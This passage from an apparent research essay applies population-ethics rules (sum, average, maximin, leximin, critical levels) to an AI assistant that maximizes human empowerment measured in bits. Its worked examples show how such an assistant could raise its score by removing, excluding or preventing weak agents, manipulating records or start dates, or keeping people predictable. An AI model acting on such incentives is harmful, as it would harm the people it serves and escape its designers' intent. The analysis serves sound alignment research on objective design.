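Copying an existing agent has the same effect if the assistant chooses which one to copy. Duplicating all four agents in the first example leaves the mean at 5.5, so more copies don't always raise it. But ten extra copies of the 10-bit agent, each with its own independent options, raise the mean to 8.7 (own calculation). The mean can never exceed the empowerment of the strongest agent. One agent at that level, with nobody else, therefore gives the highest possible score, and the assistant doesn't need an unlimited supply of new agents.

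### The sadistic conclusion without negative numbers

The average rule can also rank adding one powerless agent above adding several capable ones. With ten people at 10 bits each, adding one agent with 0 bits lowers the mean to 100/11, or 9.09. Adding ten agents with 8 bits each lowers it to 180/20, or 9.0, so the average rule ranks this lower, even though each new agent would have 256 options. The sum and worst-off rules both rank adding the ten higher (own calculation).

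If the assistant were allowed to add nobody, it would do so and keep the mean at 10. The comparison matters when it has to choose which agents to add, for instance when a developer asks it which of two groups to run.

This is the counterpart of what Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). In his version, adding people with negative wellbeing can be better than adding people with positive wellbeing. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, gives an example with ten people at wellbeing level 10. Adding one person at −1 gives a mean of 9, while adding a hundred people at 1 gives a mean of about 1.8. Under the average view, it is therefore better to add the one person whose life is not worth living.

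Empowerment, by contrast, has no negative values, and an agent with zero bits may be content or feel nothing. Choosing such an agent over ten capable ones is strange and wasteful, but not necessarily cruel.

However, the lack of negative numbers does not protect the average rule from Arrhenius's conclusion. Suppose a designer decides that 2 bits is the least control anyone should have and subtracts 2 from every score. The ten people now have 8 each, the powerless newcomer has −2 and the ten alternative newcomers have 6 each. The mean is 7.09 with the powerless newcomer and 7.0 with the ten alternatives (own calculation). The ranking is the same as before, and shifting every score by the same amount never changes it. If 0 bits is a terrible condition for the newcomer, the average rule reaches that conclusion whether or not the newcomer's score is negative.

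The gap between the two groups of newcomers can be very wide. Suppose N people have E bits each. One powerless newcomer lowers the mean by E/(N + 1). A group of q newcomers with e bits each lowers it by q(E − e)/(N + q), which approaches E − e as q grows. The powerless newcomer therefore ranks above a large enough group whenever

e < E × N/(N + 1).

With ten people at 10 bits, this includes every level below 9.09 bits, and with a thousand, every level below 9.99 bits (own calculation). Eckersley (2019) makes the same point about wellbeing in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, which applies results from population ethics to the objectives of AI systems. The people whom the average view excludes can be almost as happy as the original group.

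### Only France survives

Most of these results involve agents who have little control compared with the others. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a case in which everyone would live well. In one future, the quality of life rises in every nation until even the worst-off people have lives well worth living, and for many centuries the French are the best off. In another, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists can make only enough antidote for France. All other nations die out. The French lose the art, literature and technology they would have imported, so even they are slightly worse off than in the first future.

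The average is higher in the second future, because the billions of people who would have lived less well than the French never exist. Parfit calls this absurd, since those people would have had good lives and benefited the French.

Suppose empowerment is measured in bits. In the first future, ten people have 10 bits each and ninety have 8 each, so the mean is 8.2. In the second, only the ten exist, with 9 bits each, so the mean is 9 (own calculation). A rule against killing would not stop an assistant from bringing about the second future, because the other nations can disappear without anyone dying early.

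Parfit imagines that only Adam and Eve ever live, and that their lives are wonderful. The average view implies that this is better than having a billion billion other people instead, with lives almost as good. He finds this hard to believe but not absurd, because in one respect the larger population is worse. But he calls it absurd that, on the average view, the outcome is worse if the billion billion people live in addition to Adam and Eve, even though nobody is worse off.

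This objection is weaker for empowerment if the extra agents are thermostats. The average rule would discourage an assistant from filling the world with thermostats when people already have much more control, and most people would agree with that result. But the rule would also discourage the assistant from adding people with few options, because they too would lower the average.

The average rule can also favour adding weakly empowered agents. In Parfit's last case, Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and their tyrants promise to make any children they have suffer slightly less. The average view implies that people ought to have these children, because they would raise the average. Similarly, if ten prisoners have 1 bit each, the average rule favours adding ten more with 1.5 bits, which raises the mean to 1.25 (own calculation). The sum rule also favours adding them,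 because it never counts a new agent as a loss.

### Separability

Parfit's best-known objection to averaging is that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. If we average over everyone who ever lives, it would be relevant, because a child born today is more likely to lower the average if the ancient Egyptians lived very well. Leaving out the dead doesn't solve the problem, because the quality of life in the distant future would still affect whether a birth today was good.

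The average view fails a condition called separability, which requires that the ranking of two options not depend on how many people the choice leaves unaffected or how well off those people are.

Let the unaffected group have k members with a total of T bits. The sum rule compares Sₓ + T with Sᵧ + T, where Sₓ and Sᵧ are the totals for everyone else. T cancels, so the group makes no difference. The average rule compares

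(Sₓ + T)/(nₓ + k) with (Sᵧ + T)/(nᵧ + k).

If nₓ and nᵧ are equal, the denominators are equal too and T cancels again. If the two options contain different numbers of people, T and k can reverse the ranking.

This is why the 3-bit newcomer from earlier lowers the mean of four agents but raises it if the assistant also counts ten powerless agents on the far side of the world.

Two assistants serving the same four agents could therefore give opposite advice if they keep different records of everyone else. Someone could also manipulate the rule to get a new agent approved, by first registering many powerless agents elsewhere to lower the mean that the new agent has to exceed.

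When the unaffected group is very large, the average rule behaves much like a sum. If the group has k agents with mean empowerment M, adding q agents with a total of s bits changes the overall mean by (s − qM)/(k + q), which is close to (s − qM)/k when k is much larger than q. The assistant then ranks additions almost exactly by s − qM, the new agents' total bits minus M for each of them. If M is close to zero, this is nearly the same as their total bits, so the assistant can prefer adding a crowd of one-switch agents when a million powerless agents already exist.

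How a person compares with others doesn't seem to be a good reason to reject full separability. Someone with 6 bits may have less standing in a city where everyone else has 9, but if that changes what they can do, their empowerment should already reflect it. If they never meet the people in the city, the comparison seems irrelevant.

### Defences of the average view

In *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, Pressman (2015) argues for the average view over its rivals, despite a near consensus that it is absurd, because every theory of population ethics seems to have unpalatable implications. If every alternative is also flawed, the objections above may not refute averaging as a theory, but they still describe what an assistant would do if it maximized an average.

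*The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) gives a more direct reason to care about averages. A huge total may come from great lives or from a vast number of lives barely worth living, but if the average is very high, many people must be living great lives. Grill also thinks that many of us care little about how many people there will be, as long as humanity continues with enough people for life to be rich and varied.

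A high average is less reliable evidence of many great lives when it is measured in bits of empowerment. If one program has 1,000 bits because it can set a switch a thousand times, and ninety-nine people have 0 bits, the mean is 10 bits, the same as if all hundred agents had 10 bits each (own calculation). Grill acknowledges that a high average is compatible with great inequality, but an assistant that can build such programs could exploit this.

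#### Scoring whole lives

Like Blackorby and colleagues, Grill answers the removal problem by averaging over whole lives, so that an early death usually lowers the average. The exception is someone whose remaining life would be bad for them overall, and Grill finds it intuitive that an earlier death would be better in that case.

We could do something similar for empowerment by adding up each agent's bits over its lifetime. Suppose one person has 10 bits every year and another has 1 bit every year, and both live for 80 years. Their lifetime scores are 800 and 80, with a mean of 440. If the second person dies at 40, the mean falls to 420 (own calculation). The assistant then gains nothing by killing the weaker person, unless the death benefits others.

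The lifetime score has to be a total. Hurka shows that if a theory averages within each life as well as between lives, it favours killing someone whose future will be happy but less happy than their past. The same problem arises for empowerment when it declines in old age. A person with 10 bits for 60 years and 4 bits for the next 20 has an average of 8.5, which would have been 10 if they had died at 60 (own calculation). However, a total can count the same future choices more than once, because each empowerment score already covers several future steps.

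Under lifetime scoring, an assistant can still raise the average by preventing lives that would fall below it. In another of Hurka's examples, lives have so far contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, and future lives will contain 90,000 because winter has disappeared. If we average over all the lives in history, we must stop having children and let humanity die out. The assistant can also still raise the average by excluding people with low scores, because dropping someone from the list removes their whole life from the calculation.

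#### Adding up averages

Grill's *Sum of Averages* view is meant to stop the ancient Egyptians from mattering. It groups people by when they are born, averages lifetime wellbeing within each group and adds the averages together:

V = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ,

where aₜ is the average for people born in period t. (Grill would smooth the averages over about thirty years, so that a single year without births doesn't count as zero.) Letting humanity die out is now a loss, because every future group with a positive average adds to the total.

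The date of birth matters because other ways of assigning lives to periods bring the removal problem back. Suppose we counted a person in every year they were alive. In one of Grill's examples, one person lives to 80 with a lifetime score of 90, and another can either live to 80 with a score of 50 or die at 70 with a score of 48. If we average the lifetime scores of the people alive in each year and add the results, the early death raises the total by 130, because the lower score is included for ten fewer years. Counting people in the year they die can also reward early death.

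Grouping people by birth blocks this incentive to kill, but an assistant can still raise a group's average by preventing a below-average birth. If a group would contain one person with a score of 10 and another with 2, preventing the second person's birth raises the average from 6 to 10 (own calculation).

It also gives the assistant a reason to manipulate starting dates. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023), a reply to Grill, objects that the view can rank an outcome higher even though the same people exist and all are worse off. For example, in the first outcome, one group has scores of 10 and 4, and a later group has a single score of 4. The averages, 7 and 4, add up to 11. In the second outcome, everyone loses one point and the person who had 4 in the first group starts later. The first group now has a single score of 9 and the later group has scores of 3 and 3, so the averages add up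 to 12 (own calculation). Human births are hard to reschedule, but an assistant can easily delay starting a program.

Adding averages over time also brings back a form of the repugnant conclusion, as Hurka pointed out. In Grill's example, 5 billion years at a wellbeing level of 1 have the same value as 5 million years at a level of 1,000. Grill is willing to accept this, partly because he values humanity's survival more than its size.

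#### Averaging only over future lives

Grill concludes that averaging is appropriate only for future lives with positive wellbeing, and that existing people and future lives with negative wellbeing need a different kind of valuation. He finds it implausible that helping an existing person should be worth half as much if we discover that the population is twice as large as we thought. He finds this more acceptable for future people. For example, he doesn't mind if a trust fund for someone born in 2207 turns out to be worth half as much because twice as many people will be alive then.

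This version is the most promising for an assistant. If the assistant values existing agents separately, for instance by adding up their empowerment, it can no longer raise an average by removing them. The restriction also avoids the original sadistic conclusion by keeping negative lives out of the average. But bits alone can't identify which lives are bad, and the assistant may still prevent future agents that would have below-average empowerment.

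Grill also points out that the average view ranks outcomes but does not by itself tell anyone how to act. A person who accepts the ranking can still refuse to kill. But an assistant that simply maximizes the average chooses its actions by the ranking, so its designers would have to add the refusal as a constraint. A ban on killing would stop the first step of the removal sequence but would not cover prevention or exclusion.

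#### Choosing without knowing who you would be

Another defence of averaging is that you would choose the outcome with the highest average if you had to live in one without knowing who you would be. Parfit's 1986 essay mentions this argument but rejects it. If you are equally likely to be any of the four agents with 10, 8, 3 and 1 bits, you can expect 5.5 bits. If the weakest agent is removed, you can expect 7. The second outcome looks better only because you are certain not to be the agent who was removed.

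Suppose you were equally likely to be any of the four agents, including the one that is gone, which counts as having 0 bits. You could then expect 21/4, or 5.25 bits, which is less than the original 5.5 (own calculation). This is the same as still dividing by four after the agent has gone. Keeping the denominator fixed removes the gain from ending, preventing or excluding an agent, although dropping one with 0 bits still doesn't lower the average.

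But dividing every total by the same number ranks outcomes as the sum rule does, so the assistant would again have a reason to create many weakly empowered agents. The designers could avoid this by adding up the empowerment of only the original four agents, but then the assistant would give no weight to the empowerment of a child born next year.

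## The worst-off rule: an assistant that protects the least empowered agent

Suppose ninety-nine agents each have 12 bits of empowerment, enough to choose among 4,096 outcomes, and one agent has 1 bit, enough to choose between two. The worst-off rule gives this population a value of 1. If no agents join or leave, the value rises only if the last agent gains empowerment.

An assistant that follows the rule will accept almost any loss to the other agents. It would cut ninety-nine agents from 12 bits to 1.1 if that raised the weakest agent from 1 bit to 1.1, a total loss of about 1,079 bits for a gain of a tenth of a bit (own calculation). The rule gives no weight to helping the ninety-nine until the weakest agent has caught up with them.

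### When nothing helps the weakest agent

Some agents cannot gain any empowerment, such as a person in a coma that no treatment can reverse, or a heater controller with one switch, which has 1 bit by design. If the 1-bit agent cannot gain any, every policy that leaves the others with at least 1 bit has the same value. The assistant is indifferent between giving the other ninety-nine agents 20 bits each and leaving them with 1 bit each.

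When policies tie, the program still has to pick one, so what happens to the other ninety-nine agents could depend on the order in which it lists the policies. In practice, its estimates would rarely tie exactly, and it would pick whichever policy it estimated would give the weakest agent more empowerment, even if the difference were only a millionth of a bit.

This situation would be common because in any large population somebody is unconscious or newly born, and an assistant that scores people moment by moment will give them close to 0 bits of empowerment. Counting even one machine as an agent when it controls nothing also fixes the minimum at zero.

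A distant agent can change how the worst-off rule ranks policies. Suppose one policy leaves two people with 5 bits of empowerment each, and another leaves them with 3 and 20. The worst-off rule ranks the first policy higher. If the assistant also counts a powerless agent on the far side of the world, both policies have a minimum of 0 and they tie (own calculation). Under the average rule, counting such an agent can change the ranking only when the number of agents differs between the policies.

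### Removing the weakest agent

Removing the 1-bit agent, or leaving it alone but no longer counting it, raises the worst-off value from 1 to 12. The same acts raise the average only from 11.89 to 12, a gain one hundredth as large (own calculation). When nothing helps the weakest agent, removing or excluding it is the only way to raise the worst-off value, so the assistant would do it even if everyone else lost a great deal of empowerment. For example, if removing it left the other ninety-nine agents with 2 bits each, the value would still double from 1 to 2.

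The problem remains even when the assistant can help the weakest agent. Raising that agent to 12 bits and removing it both give a minimum of 12 bits, so the rule ranks them equally. If the assistant can raise the agent only to 11 bits, the rule ranks removal higher.

If several agents are tied at the bottom, the assistant has to remove all of them to raise the minimum. For the agents with 10, 8, 3 and 1 bits in the section on averaging, removing the weakest one at a time raises the minimum from 1 to 3, then to 8 and then to 10. Here too, scoring whole lives blocks the incentive to kill agents, but not the incentive to prevent low-scoring agents from coming into existence or to exclude them.

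### Newcomers and Bossert's rule

The simplest way to compare populations of different sizes is to compare their worst-off members and ignore the sizes. *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size* (Bossert, 1990) derives this maximin ranking from an axiom about adding one person, together with standard conditions for fixed populations. *Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber, 2018) notes that, under this ranking, one individual alone is better than any population whose worst-off member is worse off than that individual.

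The worst-off rule therefore ranks one agent with 12.1 bits of empowerment above a million agents with 12 bits each. The single agent has about 4,390 options, 7% more than the 4,096 that each of the million has (own calculation). The average rule gives the same ranking, while the sum rule ranks the million far higher.

If a million newcomers with 1,000 bits each joined the original hundred agents without affecting them, the value would stay at 1 bit. A single newcomer with 0.9 bits would lower it to 0.9. A newcomer can raise the value only by increasing the empowerment of every agent tied for the lowest level. For example, a carer might do this by giving the weakest agent a way to communicate.

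The neutral levels are therefore the current minimum and every level above it. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, studies rankings with more than one neutral level and shows that under some plausible conditions these levels must form an interval.

An assistant that follows this rule has no reason to fill the world with weakly empowered agents. But if it scores agents moment by moment, it has a strong reason to discourage births, because a newborn controls almost nothing. The first birth in a population of capable adults would lower the overall score nearly to zero, no matter how much control the child would have later.

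### Leximin and the missing places

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, removes most of the indifference. It compares the worst-off agents first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on up the list. If the weakest of the hundred agents has 1 bit whatever the assistant does, leximin still ranks an outcome where the others have 20 bits above one where they have 12. The powerless agent on the far side of the world also doesn't affect the ranking, because it adds the same 0 to both lists and the next comparison is 5 against 3.

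Leximin still gives the weakest agent absolute priority, so it would also cut the ninety-nine to 1.1 bits to give the last agent a tenth of a bit. (Heitzig and Potham's measure of aggregate human power is a smoother rule that favours weak agents without ignoring gains to the rest.)

Leximin also needs lists of equal length. If we compare ninety-nine agents at 12 bits with a hundred at 12 bits, the first ninety-nine places tie and the shorter list has no hundredth, so we need a convention for the missing place.

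Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Leximin population ethics*, fill the missing places with a fixed critical level, α, and then apply leximin. They return to this critical-level leximin in *Population issues in social-choice theory, welfare economics and ethics* (2005). If nobody else is affected, adding an agent above α makes the outcome better, adding one below α makes it worse, and adding one at exactly α leaves it equally good. This holds however much empowerment the other agents have.

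The choice of α therefore determines whether the assistant should remove the 1-bit agent. Removal replaces the agent's 1 bit with a filler at α, so it is an improvement when α is above 1. Suppose that removing an agent doesn't affect the others. If α is 6 bits, removing any agent with fewer than 6 is then an improvement. If α is 0, removing any agent that has some control is a loss.

But setting α to 0 has an extreme consequence. Zuber points out that critical-level leximin ranks a population with excellent lives below a population that has one more person but where everyone is barely above the critical level. For example, ten people with 20 bits each rank below eleven agents whose switches fail 40% of the time, which gives them 0.029 bits each. The rule adds a filler at 0 bits to the ten people to make the groups equal in size, and the filler is worse off than any of the eleven agents. Under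 the sum rule, it took about 6,900 of these agents to outweigh the ten people.

With a higher α, agents need more empowerment for a larger population of them to rank above a smaller, better-off one. Kamaga's *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles* (2017) extends the rule to infinite sequences of generations and shows that a positive α avoids the repugnant conclusion. A weaker version remains, in which enough lives just above α are better than a population of much better lives. With α at 6 bits, eleven agents with 6.1 bits each still rank above ten with 20. A positive α also makes it bad to add agents between 0 and α, even if they have worthwhile lives and affect nobody else.

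#### Critical levels that vary

The filler can vary between comparisons. Blackorby and colleagues also examine positional-extension leximin, a family of rules that allows the critical level to change, but they argue that a fixed level is ethically more attractive. Arlegi Pérez, Ballester Oyarzun and colleagues (2000), in *Variable population egalitarian ethics and the critical-level*, also study a leximin rule with a variable filler.

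Zuber proposes a leximin rule that fills the smaller population's missing places with copies of its best-off member. The rule can also give larger populations extra weight, which this example leaves out. If the assistant removes the 8-bit agent from the group with 10, 8, 3 and 1 bits, the remaining agents and the filler have 10, 10, 3 and 1, which leximin ranks above the original group. Comparing only minimums gave the assistant no reason to remove this agent, since it wasn't the weakest (own calculation).

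### Giving larger populations more weight

Zuber also changes the maximin rule itself, by multiplying the minimum by a weight that depends on the size of the population. If n agents have a minimum of w bits, the value is

V = κₙ × w,

where κ₁ = 1 and κₙ never falls as n grows. (For wellbeing, the weight applies only to positive minimums, but bits are never negative.) Setting every weight to 1 gives Bossert's rule. Setting κₙ = n multiplies the minimum by the number of agents, which equals the sum when all agents have the same empowerment.

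Weights of the form κₙ = n^θ, with θ between 0 and 1, cover the range between these two. In the earlier example, where agents divide 3,000 buttons equally, the value is highest when each agent has e^(1/θ) options, as long as this number is no more than 3,000 (own calculation).

| θ | Best number of agents | Bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,100 | 1.44 |
| 1/2 | about 406 | 2.89 |
| 1/4 | about 55 | 5.77 |
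| 0 | 1 | 11.55 |

Zuber compares egalitarian and utilitarian rules in a numerical model of a renewable resource, giving both the same weight on population size. The best population sizes under the two rules usually differ very little. In this model, the weight on population size matters much more than whether the rule protects the worst-off or averages.

These rules always avoid the sadistic conclusion, and they avoid the repugnant conclusion exactly when the weights have an upper limit. For example, κₙ = 2(1 − ½ⁿ) starts at 1 and approaches 2. With these weights, a million agents with 12 bits each have a value of almost 24 and rank above one agent with 12.1 bits. However, no number of agents with 6 bits each can outrank one agent with 12 bits (own calculation).

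The weights do little to protect the weakest agent. Even with κₙ = n, removing the 1-bit agent from the hundred raises the value from 100 × 1 = 100 to 99 × 12 = 1,188. Removing that agent would raise the value as long as it had less than 11.88 bits (own calculation). If the weakest agent has 0 bits, the value is zero whatever the weight, so the indifference also returns.

The plain minimum needs only the order of the scores, and using weights also gives up that advantage. With κ₂ = 2, two agents with 8 bits each rank above one agent with 12 bits, 16 to 12. If we measure empowerment by the number of options instead of in bits, the single agent ranks higher, 4,096 to 512 (own calculation).

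The next table applies four of the rules to the cases above (own calculation).

| Rule | Removing the 1-bit agent from the hundred | One agent at 12.1 bits or a million at 12 | Ten agents at 20 bits or eleven at 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bossert's maximin | Better | The one | The ten |
| Minimum times n | Better | The million | The ten |
| Critical-level leximin, α = 0 | Worse | The million | The eleven |
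| Critical-level leximin, α = 6 | Better | The million | The eleven |

None of these rules both favors keeping the 1-bit agent and ranks the ten agents with 20 bits above the eleven. Changing α doesn't help, because removing the 1-bit agent counts as a loss only if α is below 1, and the eleven agents then rank higher.

### An argument from small sacrifices

Zuber derives absolute priority for the weakest agent, which seems extreme, from premises that seem moderate. One is that for any gain to a single worst-off person, there is some smaller loss that any number of better-off people should each accept. Another is that if one option is at least as good as a second for each of two separate groups, it is at least as good for both groups together.

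Suppose we accept a loss of 0.1 bits for each better-off agent as the price of raising one agent from 1 bit to 2. The argument then runs as follows, with numbers from the opening example (own calculation):

1. Make a hundred copies of the population, so that 100 agents have 1 bit and 9,900 have 12.
2. Raise one of the weak agents to 2 bits and take 0.1 bits from each of the 9,900. This is acceptable by the first premise, and leaving the other weak agents unchanged makes no difference by the second.
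3. Repeat this for each of the other 99 weak agents. The 9,900 have now lost 10 bits each, so all 10,000 agents have 2 bits.
4. The result is at least as good as the starting point. Since this holds for a hundred copies of the population, it also holds for one.

Under the worst-off rule, an outcome where a hundred agents have 2 bits of empowerment each is at least as good as one where ninety-nine have 12 bits and one has 1. Moving from the second outcome to the first takes 990 bits in total from the ninety-nine and gives the last agent one more.

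The argument depends on a loss of 0.1 bits per agent counting the same however many agents bear it. Such a loss removes about 7% of an agent's options. A supporter of the sum rule would let nine agents lose this much to give another agent one bit, but would not let 9,900 agents do so. Anyone who thinks that no number of slight losses can outweigh a serious one will find the premise more convincing.

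The copies are only a step in the proof, and its conclusion applies only to populations of the same size. The argument therefore gives no reason to remove a weak agent or prevent its birth. Zuber needs further conditions, including one that guarantees a critical level, to compare populations of different sizes.

### Rawls and Van Parijs

John Rawls gave the best-known defence of a worst-off rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their position in it. He argued that they would allow only inequalities that benefited the least advantaged, a rule he called the difference principle. His argument takes the society's membership as given.

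*Who are the Least Advantaged* (2006) notes that readers usually interpret this principle as leximin, but that Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group, which includes more than the strictly worst-off. An assistant that gave priority to the ten least empowered of the hundred agents would start with a group total of 109 bits. Giving the ninety-nine one more bit each would raise that total to 118, so the assistant would have a reason to help them even if nothing helps the last agent. But removing the last agent instead would raise the total to 120, because another agent with 12 bits would take its place in the group (own calculation).

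Whether Rawls's argument protects the weakest agent depends on who is choosing, as it did for averages. If the choosers know they will be among the agents who exist afterwards, removing the weakest raises their guaranteed minimum from 1 bit to 12. If each could turn out to be any of the hundred, including the one removed, removal guarantees them nothing, so cautious choosers would keep everyone.

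We can't solve the problem of new agents by adding everyone who might ever exist to the list of choosers. Every option leaves some possible agent uncreated, with 0 bits, so all options tie on the worst-off place. If the choosers break the tie by leximin, they prefer the option with the fewest places at 0, which is the one that gives the most agents some control. This is critical-level leximin with α = 0, which ranks eleven faulty switches above ten people with 20 bits each.

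The political philosopher Philippe Van Parijs applies leximin to what he calls real freedom in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). People have real freedom to do something only if they have both the right and the means to do it. Real freedom is closer to empowerment than welfare is, because it concerns what people could do rather than how well their lives go. Van Parijs uses the idea to defend an unconditional basic income at the highest level a society can sustain.

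A basic income gives people the means to pursue whatever plans they have, which is also much of the appeal of an empowering assistant. This is a good reason to give more to the least free members of a society, but it doesn't settle how many members there should be. If the income comes from a fixed fund, each person gets more when there are fewer recipients. Ranking societies of different sizes by how free their least free member is would therefore favour small ones.

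Zuber considers a similar problem in which a present generation shares a resource with its successors and chooses how many successors to have. Suppose the stock would give each present person 10 units if they used it all, and whatever they save doubles for the next generation. With as many successors as present people, an equal division gives everyone 6.67 units. With half as many successors, everyone gets 8, and with none, the present generation gets 10 (own calculation from Zuber's formula). Under the unweighted maximin rule, the best choice is therefore to have no successors. Zuber's formula gives the same result however fast the resource grows, because providing for even one successor leaves less for the people already alive.

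## Shared environments: agents whose control overlaps or conflicts

A new agent can reduce other agents' empowerment without using up anything they need, because its actions may interfere with theirs. It can also gain empowerment over something that others already control, which adds nothing to what the group can do. Whether its arrival raises the sum or the average depends on e + D, the newcomer's own empowerment plus the change in everyone else's total. Both e and D depend on how the modeller assumes the other agents will behave.

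### One lamp with many buttons

Suppose n agents share one lamp. Each has a button that flips it, and each decides once whether to press. The lamp changes state if the number of presses is odd.

An agent that knows what the others will do can choose whether the lamp ends up on or off, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. This is true of every agent, so the sum is n bits, although a lamp with two states can carry only 1 bit. If the others decide whether to press by tossing fair coins, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the agent does. Each agent then has 0 bits, so the group's total is also 0.

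Most behaviour is neither fully known nor fully random. If each of the other agents presses with probability p, they make an odd number of presses with probability

q = (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ⁻¹) / 2.

The agent then has the same empowerment as the owner of a switch that fails with probability q. The table gives the sum of the agents' individual empowerment in bits (own calculation).

| Agents | Others' moves known | Others press 1% of the time | Others press 10% of the time | Others toss a coin |
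|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.06 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.82 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 23 | 23 | 7.39 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.33 | almost 0 | 0 |

Adding a second agent changes total empowerment by e + D, which is +1 if the modeller treats the other agent's move as known and −1 if the modeller treats it as a coin toss. An assistant that maximises total empowerment would therefore create the second agent under the first assumption and refuse under the second, even though the lamp and the buttons are the same.

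If the moves are known, adding another agent to the lamp is always an improvement under the sum rule. A million programs with a button each would have a total of a million bits of empowerment. They add no new combinations of effects, unlike agents who divide a fixed stock of options. The average and the minimum stay at 1 bit, so adding agents is neither better nor worse under those rules.

The sum also rewards keeping people predictable. If the agents each press 1% of the time, the total is highest with 23 agents. If those 23 agents start pressing 10% of the time, the total loses nearly all its value. Each agent's empowerment depends on the others rarely pressing, so an assistant could raise the total by discouraging most of the group from pressing.

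### Individual, conditional and joint capacity

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, model two agents in one environment as a multiple-access channel, in which several senders share a receiver. Let A and B be the agents' actions and R the state that results. We can then measure control in three ways:

- Individual capacity is the largest value of I(A; R), with B's behaviour treated as noise.
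- Conditional capacity is the largest value of I(A; R | B), which assumes that B's action is known.
- Joint capacity is the largest value of I(A, B; R) over all ways of choosing the two actions together. It measures what a single controller could do with both sets of actions.

The next table compares them for four small systems. The last three have the same structure as channels that Capdepuy and colleagues analyse. The individual figures assume that the other agent chooses its action by tossing a coin. I calculated all the figures except the joint capacity in the third row.

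| What two agents share | Sum of conditional capacities | Sum of individual capacities | Joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since each has its own lamp | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One lamp that either can flip | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Two lamps, but only the total brightness is visible | 2 | 1 | 1.58 |
| A vote, with a coin toss if they disagree | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1 |

Adding up individual scores gives the right total in the first row, where the agents don't interact. In the second and third rows, the total is too high or too low depending on which score the modeller uses. In the last row, both sums are too low because two people who agree on their votes can decide the outcome, but neither can alone.

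Capdepuy and colleagues also consider agents who choose independently. In the vote, two agents choosing independently have at most half a bit of control between them, so coordination doubles the pair's control (own calculation). Capdepuy and colleagues searched numerically over small channels and found none where coordination more than doubled the agents' control.

Three limits determine what two agents can achieve at the same time. Neither agent's rate can exceed its conditional information, and the two rates together cannot exceed the joint information I(A, B; R). In the lamp example, either agent can have the whole bit, or they can take turns and average half a bit each, but they can't both have 1 bit at once. A sum of conditional capacities accounts for the limit on each agent but not the limit on the pair.

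An assistant that maximized joint capacity instead would gain nothing by adding more buttons to the same lamp. But joint capacity doesn't depend on who has the control. It is 10 bits whether two people have five switches each or one has ten and the other has none. The worst-off rule can't be applied to joint capacity alone, because it compares individual scores.

One way to keep individual scores without double counting is to take the agents in some order and credit each with the information its action adds to that from earlier agents' actions. The credits add up to the information the actions carry together. In the lamp example, if every agent tosses a coin, the last agent in the order gets 1 bit and the others get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives each of the n agents 1/n bit. Either way, the sum is 1 bit however many agents share the lamp (own calculation).

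For physical systems, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* instead treats the other agents' actions as interference and looks for an equilibrium in which no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing how it randomizes its actions. In any such equilibrium for the lamp, at least one agent must choose its action by a fair coin toss, which leaves all the others with 0 bits of empowerment. The total therefore can't exceed 1 bit (own calculation).

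### Agents that get in each other's way

The agents at the lamp compete for control of one object, but agents can also lose options just by standing close together. Capdepuy and colleagues place two agents on a strip of tiles, where each can move left, move right or stay. They can't occupy the same tile, and each sees both positions afterwards. With two empty tiles between them, they never interfere, and together they have 3.17 bits. With one empty tile between them they have 2.92 bits, and side by side they have 2.5. (These figures assume that the agents don't coordinate.)

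We can extend this example to more agents by measuring each one's empowerment while the others stand still. A lone agent has three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. A neighbour on one side removes one outcome, which leaves 1 bit, and neighbours on both sides leave a single outcome, or 0 bits. As new agents join the end of a tightly packed row, the three rules give these values (own calculation).

| Agents in the row | Sum | Average | Minimum |
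|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The third agent has 1 bit, but it takes the last bit from the agent next to it. Each later arrival also leaves the sum at 2 bits, so the sum rule scores a row of any length the same, even though everyone but the two agents at the ends is stuck. Crowding lowers both the average and the minimum. If the newcomers kept an empty tile between them, each would add 1.58 bits and take nothing from anyone, so a sum-maximizing assistant would spread them out as long as there was room.

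Distance matters in a similar way in a simulated flock. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* describes 125 agents that can each steer but tend to align with their neighbours. On average, one agent's steering has about 700 times less influence on another's future state when the two are 1.8 to 3.5 units apart than when they are closer. A newcomer to such a flock would therefore mainly affect nearby agents.

The paper also links two pendulums with an elastic tendon and lets each agent apply a turning force to one pendulum. When one agent is much stronger, it holds its own pendulum upright and restricts the other. When the agents are about equally strong, both pendulums can get upright, but each agent generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent would. In another simulation, 99 members of a flock of 100 act to maximize the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rises, while the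 others align with one another and give up their own freedom of direction.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues study the same conflict with an assistant that serves one of two simulated people. They posted their paper in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers* and later renamed it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Each of their gridworlds contains a user, a bystander and an assistant, with walls and movable boxes. The user and bystander follow planned routes to their goals. The assistant doesn't know these goals, and learns by trial and error which actions increase the user's empowerment. Each person is rewarded only for reaching their own goal, and both can stand on the same goal square, so they don't have to compete.

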